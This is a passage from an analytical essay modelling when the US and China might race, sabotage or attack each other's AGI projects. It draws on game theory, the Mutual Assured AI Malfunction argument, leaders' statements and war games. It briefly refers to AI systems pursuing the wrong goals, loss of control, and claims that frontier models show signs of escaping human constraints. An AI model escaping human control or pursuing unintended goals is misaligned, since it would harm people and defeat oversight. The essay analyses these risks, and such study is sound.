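Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round. In one version, both countries hold back until one accelerates, and both accelerate from then on. In the dilemma with a cost of 1, ignoring any income from lesser AI before AGI arrives, holding back throughout is worth 6. A country that breaks the agreement expects 7 if AGI arrives in that round and 5 if it arrives later.

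The agreement holds if the chance of AGI each round is below 50% and fails if it is higher. Cheating is worth 5.2 at a 10% chance, for example, and 6.2 at a 60% chance. A round is the time a country needs to notice that its rival has accelerated and to respond, so better monitoring shortens the rounds and lowers the chance of AGI in each. Leaders who come to think that AGI is very near may therefore abandon an agreement even if they have not changed their minds about AGI's power.

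*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by modeling when rivals choose to deploy AGI. Under some conditions, which the paper calls the suicide region, rivals deploy early even though each expects a net loss from doing so, because the winner takes nearly everything and waiting brings little benefit. Sharing enough of the prize would remove the problem. Verification slows the race during development but adds instability near the end, when one side might break out. "Preemption" in the title means deploying before a rival does, so none of these results is an estimate of military risk.

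In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In the one-round game above, that is true only if each government thinks the shared cost is high enough and trusts the other to hold back.

None of these models contains a decision to attack. In Abraham and colleagues' game, a government that expects to lose the race can speed up, but it cannot sabotage the government that is ahead. War appears only as part of the loss that the governments share. The model helps explain why governments that believe in AGI might race into a dangerous position, but it cannot be used to estimate the probability of a preventive attack.

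### Games with sabotage and strikes

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper about the United States and China, includes sabotage as one of the choices. Root starts with a single prisoner's dilemma. The two economies grow fastest if both countries cooperate, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other.

Some invented payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose each country gets 5 if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do. If only one does, it gets 6 and its victim gets 1. Each country does better by sabotaging, whether its rival is peaceful (6 instead of 5) or sabotages too (2 instead of 1). Both therefore sabotage and get 2, although each would have got 5 if neither had.

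Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play, and preemptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. The final version adds risks that build up over time from misuse, the spread of the technology, and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. These risks could give the two countries a reason to cooperate against proliferation.

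Sabotage is already the equilibrium before any wonder weapons appear, so leaders could choose it without believing that AGI would be decisive. As in the earlier sabotage example, strong beliefs about AGI matter more for explaining why a government would accept the risk of a serious war.

Repeated interaction makes matters worse in Root's models, while Abraham and colleagues find that it can support cooperation. The two results may be compatible, because repetition helps only if governments fear being punished later for cheating, and a government that expects a decisive weapon to protect it from punishment has little reason to cooperate.

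Root calls the strikes preemptive, but a government that wanted to strike while its rival was still vulnerable would probably do so before the rival had a wonder weapon. That would make the strike preventive in Levy's sense.

An analyst using Root's series of games to estimate the risk of war would have to decide which game the leaders think they are playing. A government that worries mainly about wonder weapons has a reason to attack, while one that worries mainly about losing control of AI may have a reason to cooperate. But fear of a rival's accidents can also be a reason to use force.

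### The argument for mutual sabotage

That motive is part of the best-known argument that rivals would attack each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a rival's race to superintelligence threatens a state's survival because the rival could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and the system endangers everyone if it loses control. They expect these fears to drive the preventive sabotage that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction depends on, and they expect the prospect of sabotage to deter bids for dominance.

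Fear that a rival will lose control of AGI could lead a leader to attack even if the rival is not hostile. Suppose a leader is certain that the rival would never use AGI against anyone, so u is zero and the attack rule gives no reason to act. The leader also sees an 80% chance that the rival gets AGI first and a 40% chance that it would then lose control, with the same loss of 0.8. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.256. An attack that removes half of it avoids 0.128, which is more than the 0.10 loss from attacking. Reassuring this leader about the rival's intentions would not make an attack less likely, but evidence of careful safety work might.

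In the IAPS article, Delaney restates the argument as three claims, with the United States in the lead:

1. China will expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If China expects this, it will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months.
3. If China does this, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war.

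Delaney estimates the probabilities of the claims at about 70%, 60% and 60%. Multiplying them gives about a 25% chance that mutual sabotage, or the threat of it, slows AI development by at least six months.

The headline figure of 25% is the chance that deterrence works as advertised, not the risk of an attack. The first two claims together imply a 42% chance that China carries out an effective attack. That includes a 17% chance that it does so and the United States does not back down. This 17% is the more worrying figure, and the headline excludes it. It isn't the probability of a world war, though, because the United States might carry on in underground or scattered data centres without hitting back.

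The 42% covers a range of actions that Delaney lists, from cyberattacks through anonymous sabotage, assassinations of researchers and missile strikes to nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere. He thinks the first actions on the list are much more likely than the last, so most of the 42% is presumably cyberattack and covert sabotage. These are one person's judgements, and there is no record of past attacks on AI projects to check them against.

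The argument begins with a belief that its proponents attribute to China. In terms of the attack rule, the claim that China expects to be disempowered means that Chinese leaders see a large danger if the United States reaches AGI first. The claim that China will attack means that this danger, multiplied by the share of it an attack would remove, exceeds the cost of attacking, C. Much of C depends on how China expects the United States to respond, though the actual response is not in the rule. IAPS notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

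Delaney has several reasons to think China would see the danger. China has a strong interest in watching American AI, and capable spies to do it. If AI progress accelerated over months or years, China would have time to notice. It might miss a much faster acceleration, though a much slower one might never give the United States a decisive lead.

On the other hand, predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder than learning from spies what a laboratory has built. Influential people in China also seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China could be caught unprepared. Delaney settles on 70% because he expects China's awareness to grow as AI has more visible effects.

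In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that people should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to AI's strategic importance as American ones. They add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little reason to spy on rival projects and prepare attacks on them, since that is their job even when the stakes are low. This is a good argument that states will prepare attacks, but a weaker one that they will carry them out, because the decision to risk a war belongs to leaders, who may not be convinced by their analysts.

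### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that mutual sabotage would work as nuclear deterrence did. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which obviously justifies a military response. Training AI models is a normal activity today, and they argue that leaders would need to be very confident in the theory of decisive AI before breaking that norm by bombing data centres.

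They also think the threat may lack credibility, because the target can threaten to escalate. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders who remembered this might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. IAPS observes that China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action, so Washington might mistake a real one for a bluff.

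Hendrycks and Khoja answer that there is a usable red line, the point at which a large fleet of AIs begins to design its successors without human help. They cite projections that the step from there to superintelligence would take months to years. David Abecassis, another critic they answer, thinks it could take days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, instead expects a long series of uneven steps with no moment that threatens total defeat. If Abecassis or Mazarr is right, a leader would find it hard to know when to attack.

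Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that red lines can work without being precise. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a government knows when someone has shut down its power grid, even if it has not decided in advance how to respond, but may not know how far a rival's laboratory has got.

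AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proponents of mutual sabotage acknowledge. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security at the main projects would have to be strong enough to keep the technology from criminals and terrorists, yet weak enough for rival governments to see what was happening and interfere. If a laboratory improved its security for good reasons, its rival might be unable to tell whether it still had time to wait.

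Another objection is that the threat gives a government little reason to stop. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argued that a country which halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed (quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja). Suppose superintelligence is worth 10 to a government that expects an 80% chance of successful sabotage. It continues, because continuing has an expected value of 2 and stopping has a value of 0. To deter it, successful sabotage would have to inflict a loss of more than 2.5 on top of the lost programme. Mazarr adds that a country could prevent the attack if it reached superintelligence first, which is a reason to go faster.

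In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that the threat would be useful even against a government that ignored it. That government would have to spend heavily on protecting its projects, leaving less for research. If it also refused to negotiate or be transparent, other states would have confirmation of its hostile intentions and could consider stronger measures. This reply offers little reassurance to anyone estimating the risk of war, because they are estimating how likely those stronger measures are.

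It also means that states could read protective measures as a sign of aggression. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening it, along with a formal American commitment not to attack China's AI progress. Hardening reduces the share of the danger that an attack would remove. If that share falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the loss that the believer can avoid by attacking falls from 0.205 to 0.082, and the believer holds back. But if hardening also makes the believer certain that the rival intends to dominate, the avoidable loss rises to 0.102 and the believer attacks. Mazarr's combination of resilience and reassurance therefore seems safer than resilience alone.

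Both sides accept that poor intelligence could lead to a premature attack. Mazarr thinks mutual sabotage would increase this risk by creating a hair-trigger balance in which each government watches the other with near-paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race itself, and that talks about red lines, agreed steps of escalation and verification would reduce it. They may be right that governments would consider sabotage even if no one had proposed it as a strategy. But Mazarr does not think that either government currently sees a decisive moment approaching. If he is right, a public doctrine of sabotage could lead them to start looking for one.

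IAPS says that people who prefer mutual sabotage to an unopposed American race might support policies such as increasing China's concern about the risks of racing. China's threat of sabotage deters Washington only if Washington thinks Beijing is frightened enough to carry it out. Greater fear in Beijing would make the threat more credible, but it would also make an attack more likely if Washington raced anyway.

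## Uneven belief in Washington and Beijing

An analyst estimating the risk of war needs to know what each government believes about AGI and what it thinks the other believes. Leaders rarely say plainly what they expect from AGI, and the people around them disagree. The attack rule counts only the leader's beliefs, so the views of officials, companies and outside analysts matter only if they change the leader's mind or a rival mistakes them for the leader's.

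### Words as evidence

Speeches are the most direct evidence of what leaders believe, but leaders give speeches to achieve something. A president may call AI decisive to win support for spending on it, or call it an ordinary tool to hide alarm.

Until September 2026, an American official who talked about superintelligence probably took the idea seriously. The word stopped being evidence of that when the government adopted it as a name for all AI. On 22 September President Trump told the United Nations that US documents would call AI "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*), and an executive order made the name official a week later. The menu above the White House's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release about a Trump interview, now lists "Lead the World in SI" as a top priority, which may mean only leading in AI.

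Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain official expects real superintelligence soon. Suppose also that before the order, 60% of officials who expected it would have used the word in a speech, compared with 10% of the others. Hearing the official use the word would then have raised the analyst's estimate to 72%. If 95% of both groups now use the word because they have to, hearing it leaves the estimate at 30%.

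Chinese statements are also uncertain evidence of what leaders believe. The White House said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to use Trump's new term for AI, "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of words, as CNA reported in *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). A Chinese diplomat who uses the term may be doing so only out of politeness.

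Editors of Party journals would not knowingly print something the leadership had forbidden. An article in one therefore shows that an idea is acceptable, but not that Xi holds it or that anyone will act on it.

Elite surveys collect views directly, often anonymously, so respondents have less reason to posture. But these surveys almost never include the people who would order an attack. The 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, for example, did not measure what Trump or Xi expected. Retired officials and professors may answer more boldly than they would if they had to make the decision, and some Chinese respondents may give the officially approved answer even when promised anonymity.

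### Money, export rules and military writing

Belief in AGI is harder to fake through spending than in a speech. In congressional testimony in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

American and Chinese spending may differ for reasons other than belief in AGI. Chan says that export controls and a shortage of capital hold Chinese laboratories back, so they might spend far more if they could. The spending is also weak evidence of what either president believes, because most of the money belongs to companies, which can earn a return from cloud computing even if AGI never arrives.

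Export rules should be better evidence of leaders' beliefs, because governments set them. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT's release: that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever got there first. Policy under President Biden came to centre on slowing China by restricting its chip supply.

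When Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Biden's former national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* argues that the critics' worries depend on superintelligence being close. Its claim that AI progress had plateaued has turned out to be wrong. But it may be right that the two sides disagreed about chips because they disagreed about AGI.

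Then, just before Trump met Xi in November 2026, the United States tightened its chip restrictions, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). If export rules reflected Trump's belief in AGI, that belief would have had to change a great deal in eleven months. But trade bargaining, pressure from chip companies and ordinary military worries could all have changed the rules even if his view of AGI stayed the same.

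Patell and Guest quote a 2025 study by Xiao of what Chinese military researchers wrote for their peers about AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind system that became better than any human at the board game Go. The Chinese researchers consistently treated the private company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Patell and Guest use this to argue that rivals may see close ties between Washington and American AI companies even if the ties are weak. The military researchers' view has some basis, since the US military has given awards of up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But military researchers everywhere have a professional interest in foreign threats, and what these ones wrote about a game-playing system may not reflect what China's leaders think about AGI.

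If Chinese leaders share this view, an attack is more likely. In the attack rule, the believer put the chance of being dominated at 51%, assuming that Washington would control any AGI built in an American laboratory. If the believer thought Washington had only a 40% chance of being able to direct a company's AGI, the figure would fall to 20%, below the 25% at which attacking becomes worthwhile.

### Washington in late 2026

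Trump talks about AI as a prize and mostly dismisses its dangers. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that in late September, after a summit with Xi in Washington, he told reporters the United States would not put the brakes on AI. He compared fears about AI to global warming and other "hoaxes", and said that people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress. He also rejected working with China on AI, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

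The slogan sounds like belief in a decisive advantage, but a leader who was sure that AGI would soon bring lasting dominance would be unlikely to sell advanced chips to the country in second place. Trump has also been inconsistent about the dangers. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes him as saying of the technology, "It may be too super."

Other Americans have made their beliefs clearer. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. Company heads also have easy access to the president. On the day of the naming order, Trump spoke to reporters after a lunch about AI, and the transcript in Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026) includes remarks by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang, Sundar Pichai, Dario Amodei and Greg Brockman. A president who often hears from company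 heads could change his mind quickly.

Some analysts outside government openly discuss attacking China. In the Center for a New American Security's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the center, recommends that policymakers rehearse the circumstances in which Washington might act to keep China from getting AGI, and the means it might use. At an online event, he said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres.

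According to press coverage repeated in a forum post by Hotznplotzn, Stokes said that conventional munitions could destroy data centres and that bombing them would cross a threshold neither country has yet crossed. Hotznplotzn could not find these remarks in the report, so they may come from the event.

Stokes does not think AGI would automatically make either country dominant, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, military power and influence, which might sometimes prove unworkable. An analyst can therefore recommend planning for strikes while doubting that AGI would be decisive. A rival would be wrong to take that recommendation as proof that the analyst believes AGI would be decisive, and even more wrong to treat it as US policy.

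### Beijing in late 2026

Xi set out his view of AI in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026. Xinhua's commentary *Let AI Continually Improve the Well-being of All Humanity* (2026) highlights his description of AI as a new engine of world economic growth and his calls to keep it safe and controllable. CCTV's *Xi Jinping Answers the Questions of the AI Age with Three Metaphors* (2026) adds that he compared AI to a fine horse that must run both fast and steadily. State media chose these phrases, so they show what the leadership wanted people to hear. None of them suggests that one country could use AI to dominate the rest.

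Xi may still expect a great deal from AI. An editor's introduction to Di Dongsheng's essay *China's AI Strategy* describes the Chinese leadership as more pragmatic than the Americans who pursue superintelligence, but also says Xi has a "messianic" belief that AI can fix all of China's problems. A leader could strongly believe that AI will fix slow growth without thinking that a rival's AGI would threaten the country's survival.

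On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote there that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that humans did not expect and might even threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, to mean an "intelligence burst". jacquesthibs reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

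The article is evidence of concern about losing control of AI rather than fear of American domination. Qing says that AI is reshaping the international balance of power and criticises unnamed countries for repeated export controls and exclusive clubs. But Qing proposes cooperation in response, starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and does not call for slowing AI development.

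Eleven days later, *What Real Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), published on *Qiushi*'s website, repeated the survival warning word for word and linked to the original. The repetition shows that the editors wanted people to read the warning, but the two articles are not independent evidence, just as two reports from the same defector would not be.

Chinese companies talk more freely about AGI. In a speech quoted in AI Snack Bytes' *While US Is Chasing AGI, China is Building ASI (aka AI Plus)*, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that achieving AGI "now appears to be a certainty" and that AI would go on to surpass human intelligence and improve itself. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Such statements also attract customers, investors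 and staff, and even if a company means them, the government may not agree.

jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they expect very capable machines without expecting the sudden leap that makes a rival's lead so frightening.

Analysts disagree about how seriously the Chinese government takes AGI. Stokes thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and perhaps never will. In NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University rejects the idea that China cares only about applications. She says some researchers and parts of the government have long been interested in AGI, although mainly smaller companies such as DeepSeek have shared this interest. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does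 not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. These accounts are compatible if a minority in the state takes AGI very seriously but has not yet persuaded the leadership.

Chinese specialists also differ over the danger. The AI researcher Zeng Yi said in a China Daily interview, *Superintelligence development* (2026), that people would probably be less able to control a superintelligence because they could not understand much of what it thought or did. Di expects America's "AI bubble" to burst. A leader who agreed with Di would have little reason to attack a rival that seemed about to fail anyway.

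### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their third summit of the year. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails". Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed how to define it.

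The next day Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

Much of what is known about Xi's side of the conversation comes from Trump and Bessent, who wanted to present the trip as a success. "Superintelligence" was also left undefined. If Trump meant AI in general and Xi meant a machine that could escape human control, they could have agreed that superintelligence was important while having quite different fears.

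Judging by their public behaviour, both leaders think AI matters greatly for national power, but neither has clearly shown that he expects it to bring a sudden and lasting decisive advantage. Trump comes closer, if he means his slogan literally. Secret briefings could have convinced either leader to expect such an advantage, and these sources would not show it.

### Four combinations of belief

An analyst who cannot tell what the leaders believe can work through the possibilities. Suppose one country is ahead of the other in AI. A convinced government puts the chance that AGI gives a decisive advantage at 80%, and a sceptical one puts it at 20%. Both governments think the leading country has an 80% chance of getting AGI first, and each thinks its rival would be 80% likely to use a decisive advantage against it. The other values are the same as in the earlier attack rule, so a government attacks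 if it thinks the danger is above 25%.

| Who is convinced | Danger seen by the side ahead | Danger seen by the side behind | Who has a motive to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3% | 13% | Nobody |
| Only the side ahead | 13% | 13% | Nobody, unless the gap closes |
| Only the side behind | 3% | 51% | The side behind |
| Both | 13% | 51% | The side behind, and the side ahead if the gap closes |

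If neither side is convinced that AGI will be decisive, neither has a reason to launch a serious attack over it. They may still compete hard for markets and ordinary military advantages. If AGI then turns out to be decisive, the side that is behind will find out too late to stop the other.

If only the side ahead is convinced, it places a high value on AGI but expects to get it first. It gains a motive to attack when the rival catches up. Once it thinks the rival has more than a 39% chance of getting AGI first, it puts the danger above 25% and attacks. A sceptical government in the same position would put the danger at only 16% even if it were certain of losing the race, so it would not attack. The side ahead might also attack later to keep a monopoly on AGI.

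In this case, a dramatic demonstration by the leading country could convince the sceptical country behind it overnight, raising that country's estimate of the danger from 13% to 51%. The newly convinced government holds back if the leading country has protected its laboratories so well that an attack would remove less than about 24% of the danger, but it would have attacked if it had been convinced a year earlier, when the laboratories were exposed.

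If only the government that is behind in AI takes AGI seriously, it has a motive for war that its rival may not understand. The leading government, being sceptical, thinks its companies are making useful products and has no plan to dominate anyone with AGI, so it may not think to offer reassurance or guard its data centres against missiles.

A settlement should also require the smallest concessions in this case. Suppose the side ahead would gain 0.8 from a decisive advantage. A sceptical government thinks it has a 20% × 80% = 16% chance of getting one, so by its own estimate it would lose 0.13 by giving up that chance. The convinced government would avoid an expected loss of 0.41, so it could offer concessions on trade or territory that the sceptic values far more than what it gives up. These figures leave out commercial profits, which would lead the sceptic to demand larger concessions.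 The sceptic may also suspect a trick. When Americans called for brakes on AI, Trump replied that they wanted to stop American progress, and he would probably be at least as suspicious if the Chinese government called for them.

If both sides are convinced, the side ahead would lose 0.51 by giving up the chance of a decisive advantage, while its rival would gain only 0.41. Concessions alone could not make up for that loss, so the side behind would have to rely on the threat of attack. The side ahead would also race harder than a sceptical government, which would make its rival more certain of losing. This is the most dangerous combination, because the side behind wants to attack at once and the side ahead may want to attack if its lead shrinks.

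In the two middle rows of the table, the governments' average belief in a decisive advantage is the same, 50%, but the risk is very different. A model that assigned both governments the average belief would miss this difference. The result applies only to attacks with an expected loss as large as the one in the attack rule. If an act of sabotage would remove a fifth of the danger for an expected loss of 0.01, any government that saw a danger above about 6% would try it. In every row, the side that is behind would do so, even when neither government is convinced.

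### When Beijing might prefer to follow

The figures are based on the assumption that coming second is a disaster. Beijing could disagree if it planned to be the fast follower that Mueller describes. It could then believe in AGI and still want American laboratories to succeed.

In the attack rule, such a plan lowers the loss from a rival's success. The convinced government that is behind expects to lose 0.8 if its rival succeeds. If it thought it could copy AGI quickly enough to lose only 0.3, an attack would avoid a loss of 0.08, less than the 0.10 it would lose by attacking. It holds back as long as it expects to lose less than about 0.39 from being second.

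Recent Chinese progress makes the strategy plausible. Zhou Li writes in *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026) that the gap with the United States at the frontier keeps narrowing. His evidence includes Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026 that ranked fourth of 189 in one independent comparison. Anyone can download and run Kimi K3, as they can models from DeepSeek and Zhipu. A country with such companies might reasonably expect to stay close behind whoever was first.

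Fast following would look like a much worse strategy if AGI improved itself so quickly that the first country's lead kept growing. Some Chinese laboratories talk about this kind of recursive self-improvement, and if officials started to believe them, they could see less reason to follow.

American chip controls could also weaken or remove one of Beijing's reasons to tolerate an American lead. The controls make China less likely to reach AGI first, as intended, but they also make it harder for China to use what it copies. If they raised the expected harm of being second from 0.3 to 0.5, an attack would avoid a loss of 0.13, and the convinced government would attack.

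Washington could face the same choice if China were ahead. Stokes recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. A government that trusts its spies to do this has less need for a military strike.

### Fearing what a rival believes

A government that is sure AGI is hype can still fear a rival that it thinks is convinced otherwise. This fear depends on a second-order belief, a belief about what the other government believes.

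Suppose a sceptical government expects to lose 0.3 if a convinced rival attacks it. It could strike first at the rival's cyber and missile forces, which would prevent 80% of this loss but itself cause a loss of 0.10. Whatever the government's own view of AGI, the strike is worthwhile if the government thinks there is more than a 42% chance that the rival is convinced and so will attack.

The rival may be just as sceptical. Two governments that both think AGI is overrated could then fight over it because one misjudged the other. The top row of the table lists no motive for either government, which is correct only if each knows that the other is sceptical.

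Protecting data centres usually makes more sense than striking first. If hardening them costs 0.02 and removes 60% of the expected harm, it is worthwhile once the government puts the chance that its rival is convinced above 11%. Once the data centres are hardened, striking first is never worthwhile in this example, even if the government is certain that its rival is convinced, because too little harm remains to avoid.

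A Chinese leader who was sceptical about AGI could easily conclude that Washington believed in it. American officials have talked about decisive advantage, a commission has called for a Manhattan Project, the president says that the winner wins, and a former White House official wants agencies to prepare for strikes. An essay published by a research centre at Fudan University says American export controls target the entire process that produces China's frontier AI. It also says Washington has recently shifted from restricting China's access to technology to competing for dominance over the global AI ecosystem. A reader who accepted this would think Washington hostile, whatever Washington believed about AGI.

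Some of these signals probably share a source, since the same small group of people in Washington and Silicon Valley influenced several of them. A Chinese analyst who treated each one as independent evidence would be too confident.

Washington could make a similar mistake about the *Qiushi* article. An American official who saw only the phrase "intelligence explosion" might decide that Beijing was convinced about AGI and likely to attack. The rest of the article gives much less support for that conclusion, because it describes a threat to everyone and calls for countries to face it together.

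### Boasting and reassurance

Governments affect each other's fears by what they say. Suppose Beijing sees a 60% chance that AGI is decisive, a 60% chance that the United States gets it first, and a 60% chance that the United States would use it against China. Beijing then puts the danger at 22% and holds back. Trump says the United States is leading by a lot.

| How Beijing takes the boast | AGI is decisive | US gets it first | US uses it against China | Danger | Choice |
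|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As bluster | 60% | 60% | 60% | 22% | Hold back |
| As true | 60% | 80% | 60% | 29% | Attack |
| As true, and as a sign that AGI is decisive | 70% | 80% | 60% | 34% | Attack |
| As true, but with some reassurance about intentions | 60% | 80% | 50% | 24% | Hold back |

Beijing can also learn something about Washington from the boast. If Trump really thinks the United States is far ahead, he has little reason to attack China, because a convinced leading government attacks only when it fears that its lead is slipping. His confidence could reassure Chinese leaders if they were sceptical and feared American strikes, but it would alarm them if they were convinced and feared American dominance.

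Chinese boasting has the reverse effect. If Washington were convinced that AGI would be decisive, Zhou's claim that the gap is closing would push Washington towards the 39% point at which it attacks. A Chinese government that feared this would do better to let Americans think China was behind, even though this might disappoint its own public.

In the volume edited by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller groups the ways to avert an attack into three: making it unlikely to succeed, threatening punishment, and offering reassurance or rewards. The attack rule gives the change each would have to produce to keep the convinced government that is behind from attacking. An attack could remove 50% of the danger, and protection would have to cut that share to below about 24%. Punishment would have to raise the expected cost of attacking from 0.10 to just over 0.20. The government sees an 80% chance of being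 dominated by a country with a decisive advantage, and reassurance would have to lower that to below 39%. The editors point out that punishment is hard to threaten against sabotage or cyberattacks, because the victim may not be able to tell who was responsible.

A leading government that believes AGI will not be decisive would struggle to reassure a rival. The rival would have trouble believing that this view was sincere while American companies planned to spend $650 billion in a year. To reassure the rival, the government would have to make promises about a power that it does not expect to have.

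Reassurance could even frighten a sceptical rival. If Washington promises not to use a decisive advantage against China, Chinese leaders learn that Washington thinks it might get one. Suppose the promise doubles their estimate of the chance that AGI is decisive, from 20% to 40%, but halves their estimate of the chance that Washington would use the advantage against them, from 80% to 40%. The danger they see stays at 13%. If they had already been convinced that AGI is decisive, the same promise would have lowered that danger from 51% to 26%. Washington therefore needs to know whether the government it is trying to reassure is already convinced.

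Private talks are a better way than speeches to find out what leaders believe about AGI. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The commitment to keep humans involved in military decisions might reduce the risk that a machine starts a war. But a human can still order a preventive attack, and a promise about who gives the order would not reassure a government that fears domination.

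In a scenario developed at RAND, Chinese fear of American dominance leads to war before AGI exists. The scenario is not a forecast, but it shows that such a war could start even if the technology has achieved little. It requires that Chinese leaders believe AGI would make the United States dominant, that an attack still seems possible, and that a settlement fails. American leaders may or may not share that belief.

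Washington's second-order belief could decide whether such a war happens. In the earlier example, a sceptical government would find hardening its data centres worth the money only if it put the chance that its rival was convinced above 11%. If it put the chance at 10%, it would not harden them. An attack could then remove half of the danger a convinced rival feared, so that rival would attack. If it put the chance at 12%, it would harden them. An attack could then remove only a fifth of the danger, and the same rival would hold back.

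## What war games and experiments show about belief and choice

The attack rule assumes that a leader who becomes more afraid of a rival's AGI also becomes more willing to attack. Speeches and spending can't test this, because at best they show what leaders believe now, not what they would do if they believed something else. A proper test would give different beliefs to similar people and compare their choices. Researchers can't do that with presidents, so they use war games, in which people play governments in an invented crisis, and laboratory experiments, in which people bargain over small sums of money.

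### RAND's Two Moonshots games

RAND ran its Two Moonshots scenario six times, as Predd, Chessen and Smith report in *Infinite Potential* (2025). Someone playing the national security adviser leads a meeting in which staff present options and the players recommend what the US president should do. In the first turn, they learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support.

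Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. They also took more seriously the options that would help American AI but could destabilize relations with China. The players disagreed about how much time they had to act, partly because they defined AGI differently.

By contrast, the players who worried most about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. In an earlier example, a leader who feared that a rival would lose control of AGI had a reason to attack. These players responded to a similar fear by looking for a deal, perhaps because an American laboratory was as likely as a Chinese one to cause an accident. A model that treats fear of accidents only as a motive for force would leave out this response.

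The attack rule predicts the link between belief and advice, but RAND didn't assign the players' beliefs. People who already distrust China may be more inclined both to think AGI decisive and to recommend tough measures. Suppose half of 80 players are hawks, and that 80% of the hawks and 20% of the others recommend an aggressive response, whatever they think of AGI. If 75% of the hawks and 25% of the others believe in a first-mover advantage, 65% of the believers will recommend an aggressive response, compared with 35% of the doubters. The gap is 30 points, even though belief has no effect on anyone's advice in this example.

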